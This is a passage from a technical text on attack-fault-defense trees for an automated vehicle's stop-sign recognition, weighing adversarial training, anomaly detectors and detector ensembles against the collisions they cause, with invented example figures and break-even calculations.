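|---|---|---|
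| 1 of 3 | 5.0% | 1.99% |
| 2 of 3 | 5.7% | 0.51% |
| 3 of 3 | 18.5% | 0.50% |

Majority voting now produces 17 times as many false alarms as with independent detectors. The miss rate of the one-vote rule, the most sensitive, has risen from 0.1% to 5%, and adding more detectors with the same weakness would not bring it below 5% under any voting rule. Two rates have improved. Requiring all three votes now misses fewer attacks, because a miss by any one detector lets an attack through and misses that coincide affect fewer attacks in total. The one-vote rule produces fewer false alarms for the same reason.

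In the tree, the shared weakness is a leaf of its own above the vote:

- An altered sign gets past the detectors (OR)
  - CC: the pattern exploits a weakness that all three detectors share
  - At least two detectors miss the pattern for separate reasons (2/3)
    - O1: detector 1 misses it
    - O2: detector 2 misses it
    - O3: detector 3 misses it

The minimal cut sets of this part are {CC}, {O1, O2}, {O1, O3} and {O2, O3}. Without CC, the tree would have only the three pairs and would omit the most likely route. If only two detectors share a weakness, perhaps because one supplier trained both, the analyst connects one leaf to both their branches below the voting gate. With majority voting, that leaf alone is also enough to let the attack through.

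Developers can estimate CC by running the same attacks on every detector and counting how many get past all three. Out of 1,000 attacks, three independent detectors that each miss 10% would all miss about one. In the example with the shared weakness, all three would miss about 50. Measuring each detector's miss rate separately, however precisely, would not show this difference. The attacks should also include some designed against the whole ensemble, because an attacker who knows about the vote will look for the patterns that CC represents.

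### Why attacks transfer between models

Separately trained models often share weaknesses because they learn from similar data. Ilyas and co-workers traced adversarial vulnerability to features that are useful but easy to disturb. In their account, attacks transfer between two models when both rely on the same fragile features, because a change that disturbs those features misleads both.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured transfer with nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. They designed each attack on one group of models and tried it on others. An undefended model had ordinary training, and a defended one came from RobustBench. These are the average error rates of the targets on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, at a strength of 8/255:

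| Attack designed on | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| Undefended models | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| A defended model | 26.8% | 21.3% |

An ensemble of three undefended models would do badly here. If each model misreads 77.4% of the attacked pictures, there are 2.32 misreadings per picture on average. A picture that fools fewer than two models adds at most one misreading, and any other picture adds at most three. So at least (2.32 − 1)/2, or 66%, of the pictures must fool two or more models, however the errors are distributed. For those pictures, the correct class has no majority, although the fooled models may not all choose the same wrong class.

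Attacks transferred best between models of the same kind. Attacks designed on undefended models raised the error rate of defended models by only 2.5 percentage points, while attacks designed on a defended model raised it by 9. Many published tests of defended models use only attacks designed on undefended models. According to Fenaux and colleagues, this can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.7. An analyst who takes a low transfer rate from such a test may set CC much too low.

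The rates for a real vehicle may be lower, as they were in the tests by Wang and colleagues on commercial cars. The digital attacks on CIFAR-10 change every pixel exactly as planned, whereas a sticker has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Even when attacks transfer poorly on average, an attack can still reliably fool one particular system, as happened with one of those cars.

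### Weak members and diverse members

Combining several weak defenses does not necessarily produce a strong one. In 2017, Warren He and co-workers tested three ensembles of defenses, one of which combined three separately published detectors. An attacker who knew all the components could still get past each ensemble with small changes to the picture. Such an attacker adds up the components' errors and looks for a change that increases the sum. If each component leaves many misleading pictures undetected, some of those pictures are likely to fool all the components.

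The case for ensembles depends on their members having different weaknesses. In the three-detector example, reducing the shared part of the misses from a half to a tenth lowers the miss rate of majority voting from 5.7% to 3.3%, even though each detector misses as often as before. Halving the separate misses while keeping the shared ones lowers it from 5.7% to only 5.2%. Developers with a limited budget may therefore gain more from finding a different kind of detector than from improving the three they have.

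It is harder to know in advance which members are different enough. Cao and colleagues attacked two lidar networks, one with 44% more layers and 65% more parameters than the other. They designed a printed cone against the larger network, but the smaller one and the camera network also missed it in 17 of 20 positions. A different network design is therefore weak evidence of different weaknesses. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the road patch affected two of six fusion models, while the patch on the object affected all six. The diversity of a group of models therefore depends on the attack, and the analyst needs a separate CC leaf for each one.

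Mixing defended and undefended models is one way to make an ensemble's members differ, since attacks transferred poorly from undefended models to defended ones. But the defended members misread more ordinary signs, and an attacker can use both kinds of model to search for a pattern. Choosing a member at random instead of voting seems to help very little. Fenaux and colleagues considered a defender who secretly uses an undefended model some of the time, so that the attacker cannot prepare for just one kind. They calculated that this lowered the error rate under attack by at most about one percentage point compared with always using the better kind openly.

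For the stop sign, a source with different information, such as the map, is likely to add more diversity than another camera-based recognizer. The map can be out of date, but few events make it outdated and cause a camera error at the same time. A construction site may do both, because it can have temporary signs that the map lacks and dust that hides them from the camera.

### Computing time

An ensemble runs several models on each image. Three models like the undefended detector in the tests by Wu and colleagues, running one after another at about 15 milliseconds each, take about 45 milliseconds. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 0.6 meters in that time. The three models can process about 22 images a second, just enough for a camera that supplies 20. A fourth model would reduce this to about 17, so the computer would have to skip images or fall behind.

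Running the models in parallel avoids most of the delay but requires more hardware. Fusion adds a different delay, because a camera image may have to wait for the next lidar scan. At ten scans a second, the wait is up to 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 meters. Both delays are small compared with the 1.3 seconds available in the earlier braking example, but they add to the time for any filter. The analyst should enter the total in the leaf for a late decision.

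Running the models on one computer also creates a common cause of failure. If the computer overheats or restarts, all the models stop together and no vote takes place. This failure belongs above the voting gate, next to CC. Unlike CC, it can make the vehicle miss a sign that nobody has altered.

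## Calculating whether a defense lowers total risk

A finished tree lists the combinations of events that lead to a collision, with and without each defense. To decide whether to install a defense, the analyst must also estimate how often each combination occurs. The example below does this for adversarial training and an anomaly detector. Its inputs are invented, so only the method applies to a real vehicle.

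### The inputs

| Input | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate, the share of encounters with an altered sign | r | 10 in a million |
| An attack makes the original recognizer miss the sign | s<sub>0</sub> | 0.8 |
| An attack makes the retrained recognizer miss the sign | s<sub>1</sub> | 0.3 |
| The original recognizer misses an ordinary sign | m<sub>0</sub> | 0.0001 |
| The retrained recognizer misses an ordinary sign | m<sub>1</sub> | 0.00015 |
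| A missed sign leads to a collision | c | 0.01 |
| The detector catches an attack | d | 0.9 |
| The detector raises a false alarm at an ordinary sign | f | 0.001 |
| An alarm leads to a collision | a | 0.0001 |

With s and m for whichever recognizer is in use, the expected number of collisions per encounter is:

r × [(1 − d)sc + da] + (1 − r) × [mc + fa]

The first bracket covers encounters with an altered sign. Either the detector misses the attack and the recognizer misses the sign, or the detector raises an alarm and the vehicle's response may cause a collision. The second bracket covers ordinary signs, which the recognizer may miss and which may set off a false alarm. Without a detector, d and f are 0.

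For adversarial training alone, a million encounters include 10 attacks, which cause 10 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.03 collisions. The 999,990 ordinary encounters cause 999,990 × 0.00015 × 0.01 = 1.50. These are the results for all four choices:

| Attacks per million | Defense | From attacks | From ordinary misses | From alarms | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.08 |
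| 10 | Training | 0.03 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.53 |
| 10 | Detector | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | Both | 0.003 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | None | 8.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 1,000 | Training | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 1,000 | Detector | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | Both | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.19 | 1.99 |

With 10 attacks in a million encounters, every defense makes the vehicle more dangerous. Training, for example, prevents 0.05 collisions and causes 0.50. Even a perfect defense with no side effects could remove only the 0.08 collisions attacks cause, or 7% of the total. With 1,000 attacks, training halves the number of collisions and the detector cuts it by more than three quarters.

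### What the calculation assumes

The analyst can add the three columns even if the events in them overlap, because expected numbers always add up. Multiplying probabilities within a column does require assumptions:

- The detector catches an attack with the same probability whether or not the attack would fool the recognizer, and retraining the recognizer does not change this.
- Crossing traffic is as likely at an altered sign as at any other.
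- A car is as likely to be following closely after a real alarm as after a false one.
- A false alarm neither prevents nor worsens an ordinary miss.
- The attack rate stays the same whatever the defender installs.

The assumption about crossing traffic will probably fail first, because an attacker can choose a busy junction. If a missed sign there leads to a collision 5% of the time, the 10 attacks cause 0.40 collisions without a defense instead of 0.08. Low sun could break the assumption about false alarms by making the recognizer miss a sign and the detector raise an alarm at once.

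### Break-even attack rates

At some attack rate between 10 and 1,000 in a million, adversarial training starts to prevent more collisions than it causes. Let Δs = s<sub>0</sub> − s<sub>1</sub> be the drop in attack success and Δm = m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub> the added rate of ordinary misses. Per encounter, training prevents rΔs misses and adds (1 − r)Δm. The two are equal at the break-even attack rate:

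q = Δm / (Δs + Δm)

Here Δm is 0.00005 and Δs is 0.5, so the break-even rate q is about 1 in 10,000. The probability that a miss causes a collision cancels because misses from both sources lead to the same kind of crash. If attackers choose junctions where a miss is five times as dangerous, each prevented attack counts five times as much and q falls to about 1 in 50,000.

The same formula works for published accuracies. In the RobustBench comparison of two models with the same network, robust training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raised robust accuracy by 67.7 points. It therefore reduces the total number of errors only if attackers alter more than 3.7% of the pictures. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt et al., 2024) reports that adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of a classifier of small photographs by 10.47 points and raised its accuracy under PGD by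 49.34 points, so the break-even rate is 17.5%. These rates are per picture and treat every error as equally harmful, so they do not apply directly to a vehicle that reads each sign many times. But they are far above any plausible share of altered road signs.

For the detector, the analyst compares what it prevents in an attack with what its false alarms cost at ordinary signs:

q = fa / (d(s<sub>0</sub>c − a) + fa)

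This gives about 14 in a million. At that rate, someone who passes 20 signs a day would meet an altered one about once in ten years. For a fleet with a million encounters, the same rate could come from a single sticker that 14 of its vehicles pass before anyone removes it.

The term s<sub>0</sub>c − a is the danger of an undetected attack, 0.008, minus the danger of the alarm. The example uses 0.0001 for the alarm, which assumes a very gentle response. With the 0.1% that the earlier false-alarm example gave for gradual slowing, the break-even rate rises to about 160 in a million. With the 2% it gave for hard braking, there is no break-even rate. Braking would be more dangerous than driving past the altered sign, because close followers are more common than crossing traffic, so the detector would do harm even when it correctly detected an attack.

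A break-even rate is only as precise as the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose developers test both recognizers on separate sets of a million ordinary approaches and count 100 misses for the original and 150 for the retrained one. The difference of 50 has a 95% margin of error of about 31, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from 38 to 162 in a million. If they used only 100,000 approaches for each and counted 10 and 15 misses, they could not tell whether retraining made the recognizer worse. Running both recognizers on the same recordings narrows the margin, because signs that both miss no longer add noise to the comparison.

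### Defenses that overlap

Training looks worthwhile above 1 attack in 10,000 encounters, but only for a vehicle with no other defense. If the detector already catches 90% of attacks, training can help against only the remaining 10%. Its benefit per attack falls to a tenth, while the risk it adds at ordinary signs is unchanged. The break-even rate therefore rises to about 1 in 1,000, which is why the last two totals in the table are almost equal.

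The overlap is weaker in the other direction. If the recognizer has already had adversarial training, the detector breaks even at 38 attacks in a million instead of 14. Installing both defenses breaks even with installing neither at 79 in a million. A manager could use that figure to justify installing both at 200 attacks in a million, although the detector alone would lead to fewer collisions. The useful comparison is always with the best alternative. For these inputs, training alone is never the best choice. No defense is best below 14 attacks in a million, the detector alone is best from there to about 1,000, and both together are best above that.

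The figure of 1 in 1,000 depends heavily on the first assumption in the list. If the detector misses exactly the attacks that the retrained recognizer resists, retraining breaks even at about 1 in 1,600. If it misses only attacks that retraining does nothing to stop, retraining never breaks even. Distinguishing these cases requires testing both defenses against the same attacks.

Some defenses may also work only in combination. In an example by Copae and colleagues, an attacker has to overcome two defenses joined by an AND gate. Adding either defense alone doesn't change the minimum attack cost, but adding both raises it from 10 to 15, so an analyst who evaluated them separately would reject both.

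*Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019), which plans protections for a computer network, reports that its plans become redundant at larger budgets, with several countermeasures for the same vulnerability. At budgets of $100 and above, for example, the plan both patches a web server and installs antivirus software on it. A second layer on a network may have few drawbacks beyond its price, but one on a vehicle adds all of its own false alarms or ordinary misses while preventing only the few attacks that the first layer lets through.

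### One risk figure or two

The calculations so far depend on the attack rate, which nobody knows. Researchers disagree about whether to estimate it and compute a single total risk, or to report the risks from accidents and attacks separately.

The argument for a single figure covering safety and security risk is that a collision injures people in the same way whatever caused it, and that someone has to choose a defense. In *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*, Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues point out that analysts often treat safety and security separately, although measures that improve one frequently damage the other. A safety team and a security team could each analyze its half correctly, and the vehicle could still get the wrong defense. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) therefore puts faults and attacks into one tree and computes the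 likelihood, cost and impact of a disruption from any cause.

Attack-defense trees offer a partial precedent for such a total. In *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012) distinguish questions about one player from questions that an outside third party might ask, such as the social cost or environmental damage of the whole contest. They answer the third party's questions by adding both sides' contributions. In their example, an attack from outside a company uses 20 kWh of electricity and the firewall that counters it uses another 20 kWh, for a total of 40 kWh. Other road users are also a third party, but their risk can't be added up this way, because a blocked attack on a stop sign causes no collision, while a blocked attack in the electricity example still uses power. A total for collisions needs the inhibition gate and the side-effect branch.

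In *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account*, Steiner and Liggesmeyer argue for two figures. The success rate of an attack is hard to estimate, partly because companies keep successful attacks secret. The probability that someone will try is even harder to estimate because it depends on the attacker's motives, experience and money and on how accessible the system is. All of these can change after the analysis. Budde and colleagues also doubt that anyone can know the conditional probabilities such a calculation needs.

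Fault-tree calculations also require events to be independent, and attack steps are not. Someone who has designed a misleading pattern will very probably stick it on a sign. Steiner and Liggesmeyer conclude that an analyst who uses a probability should assign it to the whole attack. The running example therefore uses a single attack rate that covers both designing and placing the sticker.

In their own method, Steiner and Liggesmeyer give failures a probability and attacks a likelihood of low, medium or high, and they keep the two separate. They apply it to an infusion pump that gives patients pain medication. The unwanted outcome is a wrong dose without an alarm, and it has seven minimal cut sets. Six contain only failures and have a combined probability of about 10<sup>−7</sup>, nearly all of it from a pump unit that sets wrong values. The seventh is an attack in which someone plugs a cable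 into the pump and logs in without a password. Both steps are easy, so they rate the outcome as (10<sup>−7</sup>, high). A single figure would have required a guess about how often people tamper with pumps, and a low guess could have hidden the risk from the missing password.

They also recommend adding an accidental failure to every cut set that contains only attack steps, because the failure's probability then limits how often the attack can work. This limit is unreliable for a machine-learned defense. "The detector misses the sticker" looks like a failure with a probability of 10%, but an attacker who redesigns the sticker until the detector misses it can push that probability toward 100%.

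The weakness of the pair is that it often fails to settle the decision. Adversarial training makes the safety figure worse and the security figure better, and a rating such as "high" gives no way to weigh one against the other. The difficulty is much smaller if the second figure is a number that does not depend on the attack rate:

| Defense | Collisions per million ordinary encounters | Collisions per 1,000 attacks |
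|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Training | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Detector | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| Both | 1.6 | 0.39 |

Readers can combine the two columns with their own attack rate to calculate the totals. Training alone is worse than the detector in both columns, so the analyst can rule it out without knowing the attack rate. The dispute therefore affects what the analyst calculates less than it affects who chooses the attack rate and whether readers can see that choice. The success rates in the second column are still uncertain, but developers can measure them in tests, unlike an attacker's motives.

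### Ranges and worst cases

Between a single guess and no figure at all, the analyst can state a range of attack rates and look for a defense that does reasonably well throughout it. Suppose the experts agree only that the rate lies between 1 and 1,000 in a million. The last column shows how many more collisions each choice could cause than the best choice for the same attack rate:

| Defense | Collisions at 1 attack per million | Collisions at 1,000 attacks per million | Largest excess over the best choice |
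|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 9.00 | 7.01 |
| Training | 1.50 | 4.50 | 2.51 |
| Detector | 1.10 | 1.99 | 0.09 |
| Both | 1.60 | 1.99 | 0.59 |

The analyst has to check only the two ends of the range of attack rates. The number of collisions under each choice changes linearly with the attack rate, so the gap to the best choice is always largest at one end. Including the detector is the safe choice here. If it turns out to be unnecessary, it would add at most 0.09 collisions per million encounters, whereas leaving it out could add 7.

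The result still depends on the upper end of the range. If it were 10,000 attacks per million encounters, the detector alone could result in 4.5 more collisions than both defenses together, so installing both would be safer. Assuming an attack at every encounter would also favor both defenses, because it ignores the side effects, which occur at ordinary signs.

Driving records can put an upper limit on the attack rate. If a fleet logs about 240,000 approaches and its detector flags no altered signs, the attack rate is probably below the detector's break-even rate of 14 in a million, at 95% confidence, even allowing for the 10% of attacks that the detector misses. But this limit applies only to the period the records cover, and a video that shows how to make the sticker could raise the rate within a week.

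Worst-case reasoning works better for predicting which attack someone will choose. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), the defender sets the strength of each control, and the attacker picks each next target after seeing which attempts have failed. Very strict settings delay attackers but heavily penalize legitimate users, so the defender looks for the settings that minimize the worst outcome, counting both effects. According to the paper, assuming that an attacker follows a simple rule of thumb can lead to serious mistakes. For the vehicle, an analyst can combine the two approaches by using a range for how often people attack and assuming they use the most successful known method.

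A comparison may also leave out the best option. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares defending a system with resetting it after an attack. Even a nearly perfect defense can be the wrong choice if it costs enough more than a reset, and frequent attacks can make this more likely. The paper's example sets the cost of the attack itself to zero, which would be wrong for collisions, but the vehicle has a similar alternative. Suppose the ten attacks come from one sticker that ten vehicles would pass, and a detector only records alarms, which prompt a road crew to remove the sticker after the fourth vehicle. The attacks then cause 0.03 collisions and there are no false-alarm crashes, so the total is 1.03, lower than in any row for 10 attacks in the first table. With 100 such stickers, or 1,000 attacks, the total would be 4.20, and the detector that makes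 the vehicle slow down would be far better at 1.99.

### Trade-off curves

Defenses also cost money, which the number of collisions does not measure. *Pareto Efficient Solution of Attack-Defence Trees* (2015) argues that optimizing one quantity at a time can give poor results when the goals conflict, and instead computes the full set of best compromises, called the Pareto front. A choice is in this set if every other choice that is better in one respect is worse in another.

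Copae and colleagues draw such a curve for the defender's cost and the attacker's cost. The defender first chooses a set of defenses, and the attacker then picks the cheapest attack that still works. Each set of defenses becomes one point, and the curve keeps only the points that no other point beats.

In their tree for stealing money from a bank account, the exact curve of minimum attack cost against defense spending has three points. The cheapest attack costs 80 with no defenses, 90 with 20 spent on defense, and 140 with 50 spent. The first 20 units of spending add only 10 to the attack cost, while the next 30 add 50, presumably because the attacker has a second route that costs only slightly more than the first. None of the three points includes a strong password, although it is one of the available defenses.

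A simpler calculation on the same tree gives the points (0, 90), (30, 150) and (50, 165). The difference is consistent with counting the cost of a phishing step twice because it yields both the user name and the password. The error inflates the attacker's costs and makes a defense that costs 30 look like the best first purchase, when the exact curve starts with one that costs 20. The shared leaf D in the vehicle's tree could be double-counted in the same way.

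The curve has no place for crashes that a defense causes, and Copae and colleagues leave the addition of random failures to future work. An analyst could add a third axis for them. In the version below, the attack's success rate replaces the attacker's cost, and the prices are invented like the other inputs:

| Choice | Price | Attack success | Added collisions per million ordinary encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
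| No defense | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Training | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Detector | 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Detector that needs three alarms in a row | 4 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Training and detector | 5 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

A curve of price against attack success would leave out the detector that needs three alarms in a row, since the ordinary detector is cheaper and stops more attacks. Including added collisions as a third axis would keep it in, because it causes only a tenth as many as the ordinary detector. A two-axis curve therefore tends to leave out the gentler versions of a defense that an analyst worried about side effects would want to see.

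The third axis does not remove any of the other choices, so the front grows and someone still has to pick a point. They can do this by using the attack rate to convert attack success and added collisions into one number. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) already uses harm as an axis and computes the greatest damage an attacker can do with a given budget. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, but a faster calculation from the leaves upward works if no leaf or branch is shared. That calculation does not work for the vehicle's tree because leaf D is shared.

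Trade-off curves can also be nearly flat. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) searched for the best sets of countermeasures against the BlackEnergy attack on Ukraine's power grid. Across 10,000 trials, the curves clustered around similar probabilities of a successful attack. When the options differ so little in how well they stop attacks, defenders should choose between them by side effects and price. The researchers also counted how often each countermeasure appeared in the best sets, which gives a rough ranking when no single set stands out.

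### Choosing a set of defenses under a budget

When many defenses are available, software can search for the best set. *Exploiting attack–defense trees to find an optimal set of countermeasures* (Fila and Wideł, 2020) describes a method for doing this, which builds on *How well can I secure my system?* (Kordy and Wideł, 2017). The method uses integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under limits such as a budget. According to the review *Tackling Cyberattacks through AI-based Reactive Systems* (2023), the open-source program OSEAD automates the method.

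Wideł (2019), in *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees*, explains the steps in detail. The program first lists every sensible attack together with the smallest sets of defenses that stop it. For a theft from a bank account, the list is:

| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Watch the victim enter the PIN, steal the card, withdraw cash | Covering the keypad |
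| Phish for the login details, transfer money | Text-message check |
| Guess the user name and password, transfer money | Strong password or text-message check |
| Guess both, steal the phone, transfer money | Strong password |
| Force the victim to reveal the PIN, steal the card, withdraw cash | Nothing |
| Film the keypad with a hidden camera, steal the card, withdraw cash | Nothing |
| Phish for the login details, steal the phone, transfer money | Nothing |

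The program then assigns a variable x<sub>k</sub> to each defense, which is 1 if the defender buys it, and a variable z<sub>i</sub> to each attack that at least one defense can stop, which is 1 if the attack still works. The chosen defenses must fit within the budget. Within that limit, the program can optimize any weighted sum of the variables. Wideł describes three main goals: stopping as many attacks as possible, making the cheapest remaining attack as expensive as possible, and finding the cheapest set of defenses that stops every attack that can be stopped.

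If there is money for only one defense, a strong password and a text-message check are equally good under the first goal, because each stops two attacks. But both attacks stopped by the password require guessing the login details, and by Wideł's figures they succeed less than once in 10<sup>20</sup> tries. Phishing, which the text-message check stops, succeeds 57% of the time. Counting attacks is therefore a poor substitute for estimating harm. If guessing is expensive, the second goal avoids this particular mistake and would also explain why the strong password is missing from the curve by Copae and colleagues.

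In all three goals, a defense can cost money but never cause harm, for the same reason as in the theorem about attack-defense trees. Under the first goal, the program may even use up the budget on redundant defenses, since nothing discourages them. The sum may include the variables x<sub>k</sub>, so an analyst can correct this by giving each attack a weight for its expected collisions and each defense a penalty for the collisions it causes. In the running example, the penalties are 0.50 for training and 0.10 for the detector. The program then stops adding defenses when the next one would do more harm than good, even if money is left.

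To avoid counting the same crash once for each of two detectors, the analyst can add a variable that equals 1 only if both detectors are on and use it to subtract the overlap.

Partial defenses are harder to represent in Wideł's basic model, because an attack either works or does not. A second version gives each defense a probability of failing and optimizes the average result. In this version, each defense fails as a whole, which describes a detector that has crashed better than one that overlooks certain stickers. The time needed to list the attacks can also grow exponentially with the size of the tree, and Wideł identifies this as the bottleneck. The vehicle has only five kinds of defense, so the analyst doesn't need these methods. The analyst can discard the combinations that exceed the budget and calculate the expected collisions for the rest of the 32, using the formula at the start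 of this section extended to the other defenses.

### Calculating with rough categories

Experts often can't say whether an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but they can agree that it is rare. Soltani and colleagues designed their ratings of Gridshield's cut sets for this situation. They use only the categories low, medium and high, and assign each cut set the lowest probability among its failures and the highest effort among its attack steps.

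They considered converting the categories into numbers that could be multiplied and added, but rejected this because the numbers would be guesses and the results would look more certain than they are. They also rejected rules such as "low effort plus low effort makes medium effort", which are arbitrary without data. Taking the minimum and maximum avoids both problems. It is also cautious, because several failures together are at most as likely as the rarest of them, and several steps take at least as much effort as the hardest.

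Steiner and Liggesmeyer use similar rules for the likelihood of attacks. An AND gate takes the lowest likelihood among its inputs, and an OR gate takes the highest. A NOT gate reverses the scale, so that low becomes high. Steiner and Liggesmeyer prefer three likelihood levels unless an analyst has a specific need for more, because finer levels suggest a precision that the estimates lack.

The rules distort the ratings mainly by leaving out the number of events in a cut set. If "medium" means about 1%, a cut set with one medium failure occurs about once in 100 cases and one with three independent medium failures about once in a million, but both are rated "medium". A design that requires more receivers to fail can therefore look worse, because it has more cut sets with the same rating. Soltani and colleagues advise analysts always to read the ratings together with the set sizes.

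The same rule hides most of the benefit of a partial defense. Suppose "low" means a probability below 0.1%, "medium" means 0.1% to 10%, and "high" means above 10%. A missed sign has a 1% chance of leading to a collision, so the sticker attack is rated "medium". Adversarial training adds the condition that the attack must also work on the retrained recognizer. Of the attacks that fooled the original recognizer, 37.5% also fool the retrained one, so this condition is rated "high". The attack takes the lower of the two ratings and stays at "medium", although the defense stops more than 60% of the attacks. A detector that misses 10% of attacks also leaves the rating at "medium".

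Each defense also adds its own cut set. The extra ordinary misses and the collisions after false alarms are both rated "low", but they are new entries and can happen without an attack. In the finished table, both defenses appear to add risk and remove none, whatever the attack rate. Rough categories work for a defense that deletes a cut set or adds a rare condition to it, as Gridshield's sanity check does. For defenses that only make attacks succeed less often, the analyst needs numbers, even if only ranges.

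## Checking a finished analysis and keeping it current

The calculations in the previous section are reliable only if the tree and its input numbers are accurate. A reviewer can check the shape of the tree and the label on each leaf to find several common errors without redoing the analysis.

### Five common errors

To check for a missing side-effect branch, the reviewer traces each path from a defense leaf to the top event and counts how often it enters an inhibition gate through the blocking input. The defense helps along a path if the count is odd and does harm if it is even, including zero. If every count is odd, the tree shows only benefits from the defense. Soltani and colleagues color their trees green where an effect benefits the defender and purple where it benefits the attacker. They note that consistent coloring is impossible in general, because defenses can introduce new vulnerabilities.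 A tree that an analyst can color without any conflict is therefore worth rechecking for missing side effects.

To correct the error, the analyst works out what the defense does when there is no attack and connects that effect to the same defense leaf. Even the road crew's inspection has a side effect if the crew's van blocks the sign. If the analyst finds no side effect, a short note explaining why lets the reviewer know that the analyst checked.

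A reviewer can tell from an attack leaf's label whether its robust accuracy was measured against a different attack. A complete label gives the attack, its strength, the number of attempts, the model version and whether the attacker knew about the defense. If the label on the sticker attack cites 8/255, the robust accuracy was measured against an attack that changes every pixel slightly, so it does not apply. Detector tests by Wu and colleagues showed that even training against one kind of patch may not help against another. Until someone tests the right attack, the leaf should keep the success rate for the undefended model.

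If an analyst counts the same errors in both the model leaf and the defense leaf, the tree's total will exceed the error rate developers measured. In the running example, the original recognizer misses 100 ordinary signs in a million and the retrained one misses 150. Entering both figures gives a total of 250 instead of 150, so the defense leaf should hold only the 50 added misses. Without this correction, the break-even attack rate for adversarial training would be 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the analyst might reject a useful defense.

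If the analyst assumed that the fallback action is harmless, the tree shows the alarm blocking the attack and having no other effect, so the probability that an alarm causes a collision is set to zero. This error can reverse the decision about whether to use the detector. At 10 attacks per million encounters, the calculated total with the detector would fall from 1.11 collisions to 1.01, below the 1.08 for a vehicle with no defense. The analyst corrects the error by adding to the tree what the vehicle does after an alarm and which traffic conditions make that dangerous.

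If a tree assumes that channels are independent, they feed an AND gate or a voting gate, share no leaf and have no common-cause leaf above them. For each channel, the reviewer can list the training data, supplier, computer, clock, power supply and mounting. Anything on two lists may need a shared leaf. The vehicle's tree wrongly treats its three cameras as independent. All three look through one windshield, so ice on the glass can blind them together, just as a broken shared cable would.

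### Attack-Fault-Defense Logic

Checking paths by eye becomes unreliable in a large tree. In 2025 Soltani and colleagues proposed Attack-Fault-Defense Logic (AFDL), a notation for asking precise questions about an attack-fault-defense tree. A scenario in AFDL specifies which attack steps, failures and defenses are on, and there are three kinds of query:

- A Boolean query asks whether a statement is true in one given scenario.
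- A quantification query asks whether it is true in every scenario (∀) or in at least one (∃).
- A satisfaction set query, written in square brackets, asks for all *minimal risk scenarios* (MRS), the smallest sets of attack steps, failures and defenses that lead to an event.

The expression Crash[D ↦ 1] means "the crash occurs when D is switched on", and D ↦ 0 switches D off. *BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) introduced this part of the notation in a logic for ordinary fault trees.

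The vehicle's tree with the detector contains the attack steps P and S, the defense D and the failures and traffic conditions T, M, C1, C2, C3, FA and R. To ask whether a collision can occur with no attack and the detector on, the reviewer writes:

∃(Crash[P ↦ 0, S ↦ 0, D ↦ 1])

The answer is yes, but an ordinary misreading in front of crossing traffic is enough to make it so, with or without the detector. A more useful query asks for a scenario in which the detector makes the difference:

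∃(Crash[P ↦ 0, S ↦ 0, D ↦ 1] ∧ ¬Crash[P ↦ 0, S ↦ 0, D ↦ 0])

The answer is again yes, for example when a false alarm coincides with a close follower and there is no crossing traffic. Of the 128 combinations of the seven free leaves, 20 satisfy the query. Without the side-effect branch, none would, so this query tests for the first error on the list. The reviewer has to switch off every attack step. If the tree also contains E, an attacker who provokes an alarm, and the query doesn't switch E off, a "yes" may come from an attack.

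To find the minimal scenarios that need the detector, the reviewer writes:

[MRS(Crash) ∧ D]

This query returns the minimal risk scenarios that include D, and the only one is {D, FA, R}. A minimal scenario can contain D only if switching the detector off would prevent the collision.

If the detector is imperfect, comparing the cut sets with the detector on and off gives a longer list than the query does. For example, the set {T, P, S, B}, where B means that the attack gets past the detector, appears only when the detector is on. The query correctly leaves it out because it only adds B to {T, P, S}, an attack that already works without the detector.

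The position of the brackets can also change a query's result. If AFDL follows the rules of BFL, [MRS(Crash[D ↦ 1])] returns all five minimal cut sets of a vehicle with the detector on. Moving one parenthesis gives [MRS(Crash)[D ↦ 1]], which returns only the false alarm with the close follower, because the detector must now be a necessary part of the scenario. A reviewer who expected the full list would think ordinary misreadings had disappeared. The two published AFDL queries of this kind switch off all the defenses they name, so the position makes no difference to the defenses there.

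For people who don't want to write formulas, Soltani and colleagues also designed LangAFDL, a language of templates. The first question about the vehicle could be written as:

- assume: set P = 0; set S = 0; set D = 1
- check: forall not Crash

The answer "false" means a collision is possible under these assumptions. The templates still need checking, because some don't match their formulas. One of the paper's formulas tests whether a scenario causes an overload with Gridshield on, but its template tests whether the scenario does *not* cause one. In another example, every defense of the satellite ground segment is on in the formula, but multi-factor authentication is off in the template.

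### What the published work demonstrates

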